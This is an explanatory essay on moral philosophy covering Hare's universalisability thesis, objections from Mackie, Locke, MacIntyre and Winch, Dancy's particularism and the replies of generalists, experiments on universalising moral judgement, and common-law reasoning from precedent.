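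According to *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992), this argument needs more than the logic of moral words. By 1981 Hare also relied on the claim that nobody fully knows another person's preferences without coming to have the same preferences himself. Coetzee doubts that the preferences a person acquires this way are really his own, and if they aren't, it is unclear why they should move him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty, using the example of Napoleon at Waterloo. If imagining that I am Napoleon meant endorsing his wishes completely, I could never prescribe his defeat. Hare needs a weaker endorsement, in which Napoleon's wishes count for something but no more than a Prussian soldier's equally strong wishes. That may be fair to both men, but it is hard to see how anyone could derive it from the meanings of "ought" and "I".

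Hare also had to account for a person he called the *fanatic*. Suppose B believes so firmly that people who don't pay their debts belong in prison that he accepts imprisonment for himself. He uses "ought" universally and accepts the instruction that follows from it, so he has made no logical mistake. In 1963 Hare conceded that his argument did not work against such a person, though he expected few people to remain fanatics once they had vividly imagined being the victim. He later tried to answer the fanatic by treating an ideal as a preference like any other, counting only according to its strength and the number of people who share it. On this view the fanatic usually goes wrong by giving too little weight to what he would want as a prisoner.

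The fanatic shows that the original argument depends on its fifth step, which is a fact about what B can bear, not a matter of logic. The argument will often succeed because most people share B's dislike of prison. The later reply works only against someone who already agrees to count his ideal as an ordinary preference, and a fanatic would refuse. The reply also leaves room for some fanatics. If B really would rather go to prison than see debtors treated leniently, and his preference is strong enough to outweigh everyone else's, Hare's own method supports treating them harshly.

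### Where the requirement becomes a moral one

The philosopher J. L. Mackie separated several demands that Hare's argument runs together. Meilaender (1980), in *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me?*, summarises the three stages of universalisation that Mackie described in 1977:

- **Ignoring who is who.** The mere fact that one person is me and another is you makes no moral difference. An ascetic may not say that he must avoid certain pleasures but does not condemn other people for enjoying them. A strong man may still favour ruthless competition, as long as he favours it for everyone.
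- **Imagining the other person's place.** The strong man asks whether he would want to live under ruthless competition if he were weak. He keeps his own values, so if he prizes self-reliance he may answer that he would.
- **Taking on the other person's tastes and ideals.** He now imagines being weak and also caring about what the weak person cares about, which may be safety or company and not self-reliance at all.

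The nurse who protects her relatives' secrets, whatever the danger to others, can go through the same stages. First, she applies her rule regardless of who is involved by letting other nurses do the same. She then imagines being the neighbour whom her brother has threatened. If she is fearless, she may think she would rather risk being harmed than have a nurse betray a brother. Finally, she imagines being this neighbour with his own temperament and values. He is timid and sees nothing sacred in family loyalty, so her rule becomes much harder to accept.

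Meilaender thinks that only the demand to ignore which individuals are involved could plausibly belong to the logic of moral language, and that Mackie had doubts even about that. There is reason to doubt it because, as Coetzee points out, consistency requires people only to apply their reasons wherever they hold. Someone could consistently think that an economic policy is right only if it helps Great Britain, without approving of policies that help other countries in the same way. Hare excluded such reasons from morality because he took "moral" to mean, among other things, free of references to individuals, but his opponents could dispute this claim about the word.

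The requirement to universalise starts to have moral substance when people must imagine being in the other person's place and count what they would want there against the rule. The strong man already accepts that his rule would apply to him if he were weak, so he has not contradicted himself. A critic who says that his probable misery in that position counts against the rule is asking for more than consistency. Hare would answer that moral judgements are prescriptive, and that the strong man can't sincerely prescribe what he would hate. But this answer relies on a disputed theory of moral language as well as universalisability, and even then the outcome depends on the strong man's tastes. The further demand that he give other people's ideals the same weight as his own is a moral position that a reasonable person could reject.

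Mackie rejected Hare's use of it. In *Rights, utility, and universalization*, Mackie (1984) objected that adding up preferences fails to respect the separateness of people, and proposed basic rights to life, health, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. In the example above, A may well ask why three people's wishes should be combined against him when none of them has as much at stake. Hare (1984), in an essay with the same main title, replied that he found this objection mysterious. Critics of utilitarianism often insist that everyone has a right to equal concern, and giving equal weight to equal interests seemed to him to be just that. Both men were trying to describe equal concern for people, but they disagreed about what it consists in, and an analysis of the word "ought" seems unlikely to settle that disagreement.

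### A rule that fits one nurse

Even the demand to ignore who the people involved are may exclude very little. In *The Trivializability of Universalizability* (1968), Don Locke complained that Hare's thesis seems to amount to the claim that cases are alike unless they are different. A detailed enough description of a case can turn almost any verdict about it into a universal rule.

Suppose the nurse wants to repeat a patient's secret at a party because it is a good story. Nobody is in danger, the patient has not agreed, and the law does not require it. She thinks that other nurses should keep their patients' secrets, and she proposes this rule: "A nurse may repeat a secret if she is left-handed, has two sisters, works nights on a ward with green doors and had a grandmother who kept bees, and if her patient is a retired piano tuner with a limp." With *F* standing for her features and *G* for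 those of the patient, the rule has this form:

$$\forall n\,\forall p\;\big(F_1(n)\land F_2(n)\land\dots\land F_k(n)\land G(p)\rightarrow\text{MayTell}(n,p)\big)$$

A person can write a universal rule that in practice gives permission only to her, without using names, dates or places, by listing enough of her own features. If half of all people had each feature, and the features were independent, thirty-three of them would give about 8.6 billion combinations, which is more than the number of people alive. With forty, the chance that anyone else on earth matched her would be below one in a hundred.

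Hare had an answer to this kind of special pleading. However many details the nurse adds to her rule, she can imagine a case with all of them in which she is the retired piano tuner and another left-handed nurse tells her secret at a party. If she would hate that, she can't honestly accept the rule. This seems to me the best of the replies, because nobody has to decide which details are relevant. The green doors can stay in the rule, since they make no difference to how the patient feels. But the reply has the same limits as the argument about the debtor, because a nurse who doesn't mind people laughing at her secrets can still accept the rule.

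Locke also doubted that such imagined exchanges always make sense. He discussed a case in which a critic asks a white South African under apartheid to imagine himself as black. Locke objected that nobody can take on another person's whole background and outlook. Lemasters replies that Hare did not ask for this. The white man has to decide what he now prescribes for a case in which he is black, and he can try to do this without knowing everything about how it would feel. The reply is fair to Hare's earlier argument, but Locke's worry is more serious for his 1981 version, which asks people to share the preferences of everyone in the case.

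The obvious alternative is to call bees and green doors irrelevant. Locke anticipated this with the example of Nimrod Q. Poindexter, who claims that he should rule because anyone with that name ought to rule. Hare can dismiss the name as morally irrelevant, but Locke pointed out that this brings a moral judgement into an argument that Hare presented as purely logical. Nimrod meets the logical requirement to give a reason and apply it consistently, since he would accept the rule of any other Nimrod Q. Poindexter.

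Other philosophers have tried to restrict the features without just listing the ones they approve of. *The non-trivializability of universalizability* considers people who support a claim by citing a feature that only they have. Sometimes the feature is really a matter of degree. If the nurse says that she may talk because she is the most discreet person on the ward, then less discreet colleagues may talk too, in proportion to their discretion. In other cases, other people have features similar enough for the reason to apply to them as well. This deals with many of the claims that people make in earnest. It helps less with the bees, because whether keeping bees is relevantly similar to keeping hens depends on why the grandmother's bees were supposed to matter.

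Rabinowicz describes the problem as a dilemma. If similar cases must be alike in every respect, the principle may be trivial, because on a view associated with Leibniz two things alike in every respect are a single thing. If they need only be alike in relevant respects, the principle is unclear until someone explains which respects are relevant. Rabinowicz believes one version avoids both faults without mentioning relevance. Hare's imagined exchange of roles suggests how this might work, since a real case and an imagined one can match in every universal respect but have different people in each role. Such a principle would not be trivial, but it would exclude only judgements that change solely because different people occupy the roles. The nurse's rule would pass, so she would need another reason to reject it, such as the piano tuner's humiliation.

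### Judging for oneself alone

Some critics accept that some moral judgements are universal but deny that all of them are. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France choosing between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his mother. MacIntyre thought the student might decide what he ought to do while allowing that someone in the same situation could choose differently without blame. He also imagined a pacifist who believes he ought not to fight but refuses to condemn responsible people who do. Such a person may refuse on moral grounds to legislate for others. MacIntyre suspected that Hare had built into the meaning of "moral" the liberal ideal that everyone should be judged by the same standard.

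Locke thought that universalisability was trivial, but he did not think that the student was a counterexample to it. The student might believe that it would be wrong for Louis, who is in the same position, to stay at home, without blaming him for such an understandable mistake. Or the student may think that each person ought to do what he sincerely believes he ought to do. That rule is universal, but what it requires of people depends on their convictions. Locke compared it to the case of someone who thinks he ought to see *Hamlet* because he will enjoy it. He must agree that anyone else in similar circumstances who would enjoy it ought to go too, but he need not recommend the play to people who would be bored.

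Both replies save universalisability in the student's case, but they don't describe him equally well. If he thinks Louis is making a mistake, he has not left the matter open in the way MacIntyre had in mind. The rule about sincere conviction does leave it open, but it doesn't help the student, because he is trying to work out what to be convinced of.

Peter Winch, a British philosopher, offered a harder case in 1965, from Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Claggart, the master-at-arms on a British warship, falsely accuses the sailor Billy Budd of plotting mutiny. Budd, too shocked to speak, strikes and kills Claggart. Captain Vere believes that Budd is innocent before God, but the penalty under military law for killing a superior is death, and Vere has him condemned. Vaughan (2025), in *Moral Particulars in Literature*, explains that Winch put himself in Vere's position and concluded that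 he could not have done what Vere did. Winch still believed that Vere had acted rightly, and he did not appeal to any consideration that Vere had overlooked.

Critics find this inconsistent. If nothing in the situation distinguishes Winch from Vere, it seems that Budd either ought to be condemned or ought not to be. Vaughan adds that Vere does not regard his verdict as personal, but thinks that anyone in his position owes the same allegiance to the King. *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) argues that Winch's examples prove the opposite of what he wanted, and that people face moral dilemmas only where moral theory fails to give them an answer. By contrast, *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* maintains that nobody has refuted Winch, and that his critics assume that he or Vere must have misperceived the situation.

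Winch meant that condemning Budd would have been wrong for him. This is harder to defend than the claim that he would have lacked the nerve, since people can admire acts they couldn't do themselves. A follower of Hare could accommodate Winch's position by counting character among the features of the case. The rule would then be that a captain who, after honest thought, finds it impossible to condemn an innocent man ought not to do so, and that a captain who finds he must condemn him ought to. Winch could accept this rule for everyone. But by the same rule, a captain who found, after equally honest thought, that he must hang Budd for stammering would be right to do so. If a defender of universalisability leaves character out, Winch is inconsistent, but if he lets it in without limit, his requirement becomes as permissive as Locke said it was.

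Meilaender proposes to limit the requirement to universalise to basic duties and to leave people free in how they choose to live. He discusses Captain Oates, who walked out of his tent to die in the Antarctic. A defender of Hare had claimed that Oates must have thought anyone in his position blameworthy for not doing the same. Meilaender is not sure Oates would have thought this, and contrasts him with an imaginary Oates who murders his companions to save food. We would condemn that act in anyone, without first asking about their ideals. Similarly, anyone who sees a neighbour's child playing in a busy road ought to move her, but a man who could have become a good doctor may run a catering business for country clubs if he prefers.

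This matches how people talk about vocations, and it seems right about Oates and the caterer. One can also describe these cases in universal terms by saying that everyone is permitted to do what Oates did and nobody is required to. Meilaender would reply that this doesn't explain why Oates could truthfully say that he *ought* to go. Vere's decision differs from a choice of career because Budd's life is at stake, and Budd could reasonably object if his fate depended on which captain was in command. The pressure to universalise a verdict is much greater when it concerns what one person may do to another than when the judge is mainly deciding what to do with his own life.

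### "What if everyone did that?"

People often call several different tests "universalising". In Hare's test, a person asks whether she could accept the verdict on one kind of case whichever role she occupied. In Kant's universal law test, a person may act on a maxim only if she could at the same time will that everyone act on it. Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in difficulty acted on his maxim, it would defeat its own purpose, because nobody would believe such promises and he could not get a loan by making one.

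The two tests can give different results. If all creditors imprisoned their debtors, imprisonment would still be an effective threat, perhaps more so than before. B's maxim therefore passes the self-defeat test, even though B can't accept being imprisoned himself. Kant also rejected some maxims that could exist as universal laws but that nobody could rationally will, such as never helping anyone in need. That part of his view is closer to Hare's, but Kant was concerned with what any rational being must will, whereas Hare's early argument depends on what B happens to dislike.

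Marcus Singer, in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961), defended the argument behind the everyday question "What if everyone did that?" If it would be disastrous for everyone to act in a certain way, nobody ought to act that way without a special justification. This test depends on the combined effects of many people's acts, which need not be visible in any single case. A man who walks across a newly sown lawn does no noticeable damage, and he could accept someone else doing the same to his lawn, but there would be no lawn if everyone did it.

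Taken literally, Singer's argument appears to forbid becoming a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone did. Singer refused to apply the argument where it would also be disastrous if *nobody* did the act, which exempts dentists. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) suggest instead, in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, that people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the act. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and this does no harm because most people don't want to.

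### When people reason this way

Levine and colleagues tested whether ordinary people make moral judgements by this method. They focused on what they call threshold problems, where an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In their main example, twenty people are fishing in a lake when a new hook goes on sale that catches far more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three of them use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

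If people judge only by actual consequences, they should let John use it. If they universalise, their answer should depend on how many others *would* use the hook if they felt free to. The researchers expressed this as a probability that someone will find the act acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\tau\,(U(0)-U(n_i))+\beta}}$$

Here *U(n)* is how well things go overall when *n* people act, and *nᵢ* is the number who would act if they felt free to. The number *τ* measures how strongly the comparison affects the judgement, and *β* measures a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. As long as *nᵢ* stays below the threshold, *U(nᵢ)* is no worse than *U(0)* and the act looks acceptable. Once *nᵢ* passes the threshold, *U(nᵢ)* drops sharply and so does the probability of approval.

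In the first study, researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded 20 of them. Participants read twelve short stories about wrongdoing and said which of four explanations they found convincing. In 77 per cent of responses to the threshold problems, they accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did that. They accepted the explanation that the act harmed someone in only 20 per cent. They also accepted the first explanation in 52 per cent of responses about acts such as hitting a person, so they did not limit it to threshold problems.

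The later studies measured participants' verdicts instead of their explanations. Some participants read that none of the other people at the lake wanted the new hook. Others read that all of them wanted it but had decided not to use it because they were worried about the fish. In both versions only John would use it. Of about 600 people who passed the control questions, 76 per cent thought John's act acceptable when nobody else wanted the hook, and 44 per cent when everybody did. The lake and the actual consequences were the same in both versions, so concern about consequences alone can't explain the difference.

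Participants might have inferred from the others' restraint that the group had a norm against the hook. To test this, the researchers told 250 people that everyone else was interested in using the hook but would keep to traditional methods out of personal commitment. They varied only whether heavy use of the hook would harm the fish. When it would harm them, 51 per cent approved of John's act, compared with 93 per cent when it would not. A norm against the hook would have applied equally in both versions, so it does not explain the difference.

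Another study bears on the difference between Kant's test and Singer's. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. If everyone used the oil, the fish would die, which would ruin the fishermen but not harm John's business, so his plan would not defeat itself. Approval still fell from 71 to 42 per cent when many others were interested in using the oil, much as it did in the original story. In this setting, at least, participants seem to have cared about what would happen to everyone, and not about whether John could still achieve his purpose.

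Individual responses varied widely around these averages. In a fourth study, 350 participants judged John's act six times, with a different number of interested people each time. More than half of them (55 per cent) always found it acceptable, and 18 per cent never did. The remaining 27 per cent changed their answers, and their approval fell most steeply when the number of interested people crossed the threshold, wherever the researchers had placed it. So a minority reasoned as the model describes, even in problems chosen to bring out this kind of reasoning. The researchers also excluded between a third and a half of the people who made moral judgements in these later studies, because they failed questions about the story. That was sensible, since anyone who doubts that John will act alone is judging a different case, but the percentages therefore describe people who were willing to accept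 an unusual set of facts.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg argued that only adults universalise, and usually only after training in philosophy. Levine and colleagues tested 191 children aged four to eleven in a Boston park with stories such as one about Jimmy, who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. Children were more likely to approve if no other child in the story wanted a stone. Yet 143 of the 180 who heard both versions gave the same answer to both. Of the rest, 26 changed their answers in the direction the model predicts and 11 in the opposite direction. This is some evidence against Kohlberg, but the researchers advise caution because they could not check the children's understanding as thoroughly as the adults'.

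These experiments show that Locke's problem arises in psychology too. When John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule being universalised might be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on 17 July. The participants whose answers followed the threshold must have ignored his name and the date. Levine and colleagues do not settle how people pick the right description of a single act. None of the experiments tests Hare's exchange of roles, and they could not show that people *ought* to universalise.

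## Whether a sound judgement needs a rule behind it

A nurse can agree that her verdict covers every similar case without being able to say which cases are similar. Many philosophers think that a sound verdict must still have a rule behind it, whether or not she can put the rule into words. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A judgement is arbitrary unless a reason supports it.
2. Whatever is a reason in one case is a reason in all like cases.
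3. Therefore, every judgement that is not arbitrary rests on a general rule.

The phrase "all like cases" is ambiguous. Suppose the nurse keeps a secret because the patient has not agreed to disclosure. If like cases are all those in which the patient has not agreed, she has a rule that lack of agreement always counts against telling. But if like cases must be alike in every respect, the principle is trivial, and if they must be alike in every relevant respect, it is unclear, which is Rabinowicz's dilemma again.

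The word "rests" in the conclusion also needs care, because a judgement might fall under a true generalisation without depending on it. Similarly, a child catching a ball moves according to the laws of mechanics but doesn't rely on them. Philosophers called *generalists* hold that rational moral thought depends on a supply of moral principles, and *particularists* deny it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, allows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that there may be some moral principles, but he compares them to crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

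### One feature that counts both ways

Dancy rejects the idea, which he calls *atomism*, that a feature that counts in favour of one act counts in favour of every act that has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he thought atomism was implicit in Hare's demand for universality, though that reading of Hare is open to objection. Dancy's own view, *holism* about reasons, is that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case, no reason in another, and a reason against it in a third.

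When the guests at a stiff dinner are struggling for conversation, the fact that a joke is funny counts in favour of telling it. An hour later, when one guest is describing, with difficulty, her brother's death, the joke's being funny counts against telling it, because laughter would interrupt her and a dull remark would do less harm.

Dancy's example is lawbreaking. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it. But suppose the law forbids something that is nobody else's business, such as two adults sharing a bed, and a couple want to protest against that law. The illegality is then a reason to do it, because doing it would not be a protest if it were legal.

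An atomist may reply that the usual reason is still there but is outweighed by a stronger one. Dancy answers with an example about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if someone knows he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that something looks red to him is a reason to believe it is blue. The original reason is gone, so it can't have been outweighed. Dancy thinks it would be odd if only moral reasons worked differently.

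Some of Dancy's moral cases are less convincing. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, recalls one in which a father hurts his daughter while removing a pin from her heel. Dancy held that the pain does not count against the act. Yet a painless method would have been preferable, and the obvious explanation is that the pain did count against the act but was outweighed.

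Atomists can also limit their claim to a smaller set of reasons. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, held that a few basic considerations, such as having made a promise, always count, even when others outweigh them. Other reasons derive from these, so they apply in some cases and not in others. A borrower normally has a reason to return a book to the lender, but not if the lender stole it. A follower of Ross can say that the constant reason is to return things to their rightful owners.

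Dancy asks how anyone could discover such a constant reason. Seeing that a promise matters in one case does not obviously show that promises matter in every case. The usual answer is that a feature matters in a case if it would settle the case were it the only relevant feature. Dancy points out that this is true of any feature, including the colour of the nurse's front door. He also offers counterexamples to the proposed constants. It may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow while he works, but Dancy denies that this gives anyone a reason to do it. That case is harder to judge than the joke, because someone might think that even a torturer's comfort counts a little.

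### Writing the conditions into the rule

If holism is true, the simple rule about patients who have not agreed fails, but moral judgement may still have rules. By analogy, when a staircase light has a switch at each end, pressing the lower switch turns the light on or off depending on the position of the upper one. The same act has opposite effects in different contexts, but an electrician can still state the rule in one sentence.

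Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge made this point against Dancy in 2005. People can write into a principle the conditions under which a feature is a reason. A principle about promises might say:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Promised}(x)\land\neg\text{Forced}(x)\land\neg\text{Immoral}(x)\rightarrow\text{the promise is a reason to do }x\big)$$

Under this principle, a promise is a reason in some cases and need not be in others, as holism allows, but the principle is still universal. McKeever and Ridge think Kant already held a similar view about happiness. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise has no weight.

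The simple value specification that the developer fitted to the nurses' verdicts assumes atomism, because it gives each feature one weight that stays the same in every context. This limitation comes from the specification's form, and a table with a row for each combination of features does not have it.

In reply to the longer principle, Dancy says that the fact that nobody forced me to promise is an *enabler*, a condition that allows the promise to be a reason to keep my word without being a reason itself. Adding enablers to the principle guarantees that there is a reason somewhere in the case, but Dancy sees no need for guarantees. He also argued that if holism is true, any principle that happens to fit all the cases would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, then pleasure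 counts in some contexts and not in others, but the principle describing this is no accident.

In 2007, Selim Berker raised a different problem for particularists. Whether an act is right depends on how the reasons for and against it combine. If a finite formula describes how they combine, there are exceptionless principles after all. If none does, he argued, it is hard to say what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of an act. Particularists could answer that people seem to understand what it means for a friend's need to count in favour of helping, though they have no formula for combining it with other reasons.

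McKeever and Ridge are right that holism is compatible with principles, but their reply shows only that a complicated principle *could* cover the cases. A person who has no such principle might still respond correctly to the reasons in front of her.

### Concepts that may have no non-moral shape

John McDowell questioned whether anyone could always write such a principle in non-moral terms. A blow can be cruel, for example, but so can a silence at dinner, a compliment that everybody knows is false, or a surgeon's decision to withhold an anaesthetic. Someone with no idea of cruelty might study full physical descriptions of many such acts and still be unable to tell whether another act belongs with them.

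In a 1981 passage that Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, McDowell suggested that there may be no way to group together exactly the items to which a moral term applies, however many are listed, without using the term itself. Philosophers now call this *shapelessness*. Shapelessness is compatible with supervenience, which does not require the silence and the blow to share a non-moral feature that sets them apart from kinder acts.

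Väyrynen distinguishes two versions of the shapelessness claim. On the modest version, no non-moral classification is part of the meaning of a moral word. A generalist can accept this, because people could understand "good" and then discover, by further argument, that all and only pleasant things are good. On the ambitious version, there is no non-moral classification to discover that picks out the same things as the moral word. Only this version would defeat principles running from non-moral facts to moral verdicts. McDowell offered no positive argument for it. He claimed only to be removing a prejudice by showing that supervenience does not rule out shapelessness.

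It is less clear how much particularism depends on shapelessness. *Thick* concepts, such as tact and cruelty, seem to describe and evaluate at once. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) argues that anyone who holds that the description and the evaluation cannot be separated is committed to shapelessness, and through it to holism and particularism. But a person can deny that moral judgement depends on principles, as Dancy does, without deciding whether cruel acts have some hidden resemblance.

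### What someone can learn from finitely many cases

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that shapelessness would make moral words impossible to learn. The paper begins with an example in which our verdict reverses twice. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she did wrong. We change our minds when we learn that she broke it to save a life, then return to our first verdict when we learn that many more people died as a result.

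Their argument, which López de Sa (2008), in *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, sets out, starts from supervenience. If a complete non-moral description of a world fixes which acts in it are right, then for any act X there is a list of true conditionals, one for each description *Dᵢ* on which X is right:

$$D_1\rightarrow X\text{ is right},\qquad D_2\rightarrow X\text{ is right},\qquad\dots$$

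A child learns the word "right" from a limited number of cases and then applies it to new ones. So, the three philosophers say, the descriptions must share a pattern, meaning whatever allows a learner to identify the rest after seeing enough of them. A pattern that nobody could detect would not help, because the cases would still look random to the child.

McDowell could answer that there is a pattern, but that only someone with moral concepts can see it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith accuse particularists who say this of false advertising, because the exciting claim that there are no moral principles has turned into the much older claim, associated with G. E. Moore, that moral properties are a kind of their own. This doesn't refute McDowell's answer, since an old view can still be true. Väyrynen also observes that, for all we know, words such as "pain" and "belief" are shapeless in non-psychological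 terms, yet children learn them.

Still, the child has to start from what she sees and hears, and none of it is labelled right or wrong. If she sorts new cases successfully, she must be responding to something in them. Her own reactions may be part of the pattern. Perhaps funny things have nothing in common except that they amuse people like us, and right acts may likewise share only the responses they produce. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call this view *restricted particularism*. They object that people in moral arguments compare the acts themselves, and expect anyone who condemns one act to explain why they don't condemn a similar one. López de Sa replies that people who argue about values presuppose that they are alike in what they would value on reflection. That would explain why similarities between acts matter in an argument, even if all right acts share only the response of the people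 judging them.

Suppose, then, that every learner picks up some pattern. Whether anyone could state it as a rule depends on what counts as stating it. A person's brain is finite, so in principle someone could write out everything that determines how she would classify any case she could take in. That description would be a rule in the sense that a file of a trained model's numbers is a rule. But it would include her mistakes along with her insights, and it would be about nerve cells, whereas a justification should be about pain or promises. Reading it out would not explain to a patient why the nurse told his secret.

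A rule that gives the reasons for a verdict is much more demanding, and the fact that people can learn to judge well does not show that there is one. Language provides evidence on both sides. People often hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, although grammar may have rules that a linguist could find. A generalist can therefore say that the moral expert who "just sees" what to do is following principles she can't articulate. Dancy points instead to the word "and", which competent speakers use to join two claims, but also in "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "And what do you think you're doing?" He argues that they have learnt a range of uses with no common core. In a similar way, he thinks, people learn from moral experience what sorts of difference a feature can make, and so what to look out for in the next case.

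Reasoning directly from known cases to a new one may even work better than first accepting a generalisation and then applying it. *Moral particularism and transduction* (2005) appeals to results in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how reliably a method extends from examples, which show that direct inference can be more effective. A nurse who compares a new patient with the few most similar patients she remembers may therefore be judging reasonably. Whether people actually reason this way is a difficult empirical question. And even if the nurse doesn't state a principle, she still needs some sense of which similarities matter.

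McKeever and Ridge think that reliable judgement requires more structure than this. Someone with real practical wisdom, they argue, can judge correctly in a full range of new situations, and this would be a mystery unless a finite number of considerations, enablers and defeaters worked together in regular ways. Critics reply that nobody is that wise. Moral skill may be wide-ranging and yet fail in circumstances unlike any that the person has met. This seems a more realistic picture of experts, but it comes at a price, because a judge who has no rule and whose skill may fail has little to offer a sceptic in exactly those circumstances. (Sceptics about rule-following go further and doubt that any finite set of cases could settle which pattern someone has learnt.)

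### Generalisations that allow exceptions

If any feature can be a reason in the right context, particularists need to explain why some features matter so much more often than others. McKeever and Ridge warn in *Turning on Default Reasons* that holism threatens to put all features on the same moral level. The colour of someone's shoelaces might be a reason for action in some peculiar situation, but surely it does not have the same standing as pain or a promise.

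Mark Lance and Margaret Little, who are sympathetic to particularism, share this worry. They propose that many moral generalisations are true but *defeasible*: they hold in certain privileged conditions and have exceptions elsewhere. "Lying is wrong" is then like "tigers have stripes", which is still true if an occasional tiger has none. A lie may be right if a murderer at the door asks where his victim is hiding. Deception is also not wrong in a game of bluff that everyone has agreed to play, because the rule against lying has lost its point there, not because something more important overrides it.

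Richard Holton's version works better for the murderer than for the game. He holds that a principle contains a hidden clause, "and that's it", so an act is wrong if it is a lie and that's it. The clause means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. More recently, Ravi Thakral has argued that moral principles are generics, like "mosquitoes have wings" and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus". People accept both statements, although the second has far more exceptions. Similarly, "stealing is wrong" may have more exceptions than "pleasure is good".

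Defeasible generalisations suggest a better version of the second premise, which is that a reason in one case is also a reason in other cases that share it, *unless something explains why not*. The nurse can accept that repeating a patient's secret is normally wrong. She then needs a special explanation only when telling would not be wrong, such as a threat to a neighbour. The colour of shoelaces normally doesn't matter, so anyone who thinks it does needs to explain why. This version of the premise also weakens the conclusion. The nurse's verdict draws on a generalisation, but she can't deduce it from the generalisation alone, because she first has to judge whether the conditions are normal.

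Critics may suspect that the claim "lying is wrong in normal conditions" is empty because "normal" just means "the conditions in which lying is wrong". Defenders of the claim need an independent account of normal conditions, and for lying they can give one. Lies usually do harm because people rely on what others tell them, and nobody relies on anyone's word in a game of bluff. Other moral generalisations may not all have a point that is so easy to identify.

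Generalists have moved towards this position from the other direction. McKeever and Ridge favour "default principles", which are also hedged, according to a review of their *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether a full list of the exceptions would be finite, but a nurse who has to decide tonight will not have that list in either case.

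### Drawing a line without a principle

Bernard Williams questioned whether a distinction is arbitrary just because no principle supports it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he attacked the assumption that rational people must have a reason for every distinction they draw. People can ask for the reason behind any one of their practices while taking others for granted, but it doesn't follow that they could justify all their practices at once, starting from nothing. Moral theories have the same limit, since a utilitarian will also eventually run out of reasons for saying that only pleasure and suffering matter.

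Williams defended people's special concern for other human beings. When asked why a newborn baby deserves more protection than a pig, many people can say only that the baby is human. Critics call this speciesism and compare it with racism, but Williams denied that it was a prejudice. In his view, a prejudice in the serious sense is a belief that people shield from reflection because it suits them to hold it, so a conviction isn't a prejudice merely because no theory supports it. People who defend racial distinctions typically resort to false claims about the groups they want to exclude, whereas giving babies more protection than pigs doesn't usually depend on false beliefs about pigs.

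This is a good reason not to treat "unprincipled" and "arbitrary" as synonyms, since a difference can be relevant before anyone has a principle that covers it. But Williams's test for prejudice will not settle every dispute. Two sincere, well-informed people may each reflect for years on whether being human matters in itself and still disagree.

The test is also hard to apply to oneself, and Dancy acknowledges the danger of special pleading. If a nurse reveals one patient's secret but keeps another's when the cases look much the same, a generalist might, according to Dancy, demand a principle that distinguishes the cases, while a particularist might be satisfied with a reason. Some people would demand even less and allow the nurse to believe there is a difference without knowing what it is.

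The last standard seems too lax when the judgement harms someone else. The patient whose secret the nurse revealed could fairly ask why, and she would owe them a reason such as "You told me you were going to hurt your neighbour", not just "I sensed a difference". That reason would be enough even if she had no idea how serious a threat must be in general. If she also had to give a principle, she would often have to make one up on the spot.

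### Deciding from earlier cases

Courts in common-law countries often work in this way. A judge must either follow the binding decisions of higher courts or *distinguish* the new case by pointing to a relevant difference. The American legal scholar Edward Levi, in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), described this as reasoning by example. One of his illustrations was a series of cases about dangerous products.

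In the nineteenth century, a careless manufacturer was generally liable only to the person who bought the product from him. New York's highest court made an exception in *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852). A dealer had sold a jar of belladonna, a poison, labelled as dandelion extract. The jar was resold before Mrs Thomas took some and became seriously ill, and the court held the dealer liable although she had not bought it from him. Later judges had to decide which products were like the mislabelled poison. They refused to extend the exception to a wheel that burst (1870) and a steam boiler that exploded (1873), but did extend it to a high scaffold that collapsed under a painter (1882) and a coffee urn that exploded (1909).

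The judges gave reasons in each case and spoke of "imminently dangerous" things, but the phrase took much of its meaning from their decisions. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a car's wheel broke and the owner was thrown out. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held the manufacturer liable and stated a broader rule. A manufacturer owes a duty of care to people other than the buyer if it knows they will use the product without testing it again, and if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life when made negligently.

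The exploded boiler case makes it hard to believe that the earlier judges were already following Cardozo's rule, as a generalist could claim, since a badly made boiler is plainly a danger to life. Cardozo noted that the buyer had tested that boiler, and he confined the decision to its special facts. He chose which decisions to build on, and a more cautious judge could have drawn a narrower rule from them. But the earlier judges were not deciding arbitrarily, because each had to explain why the scaffold or the boiler was or was not like the poison in the earlier case.

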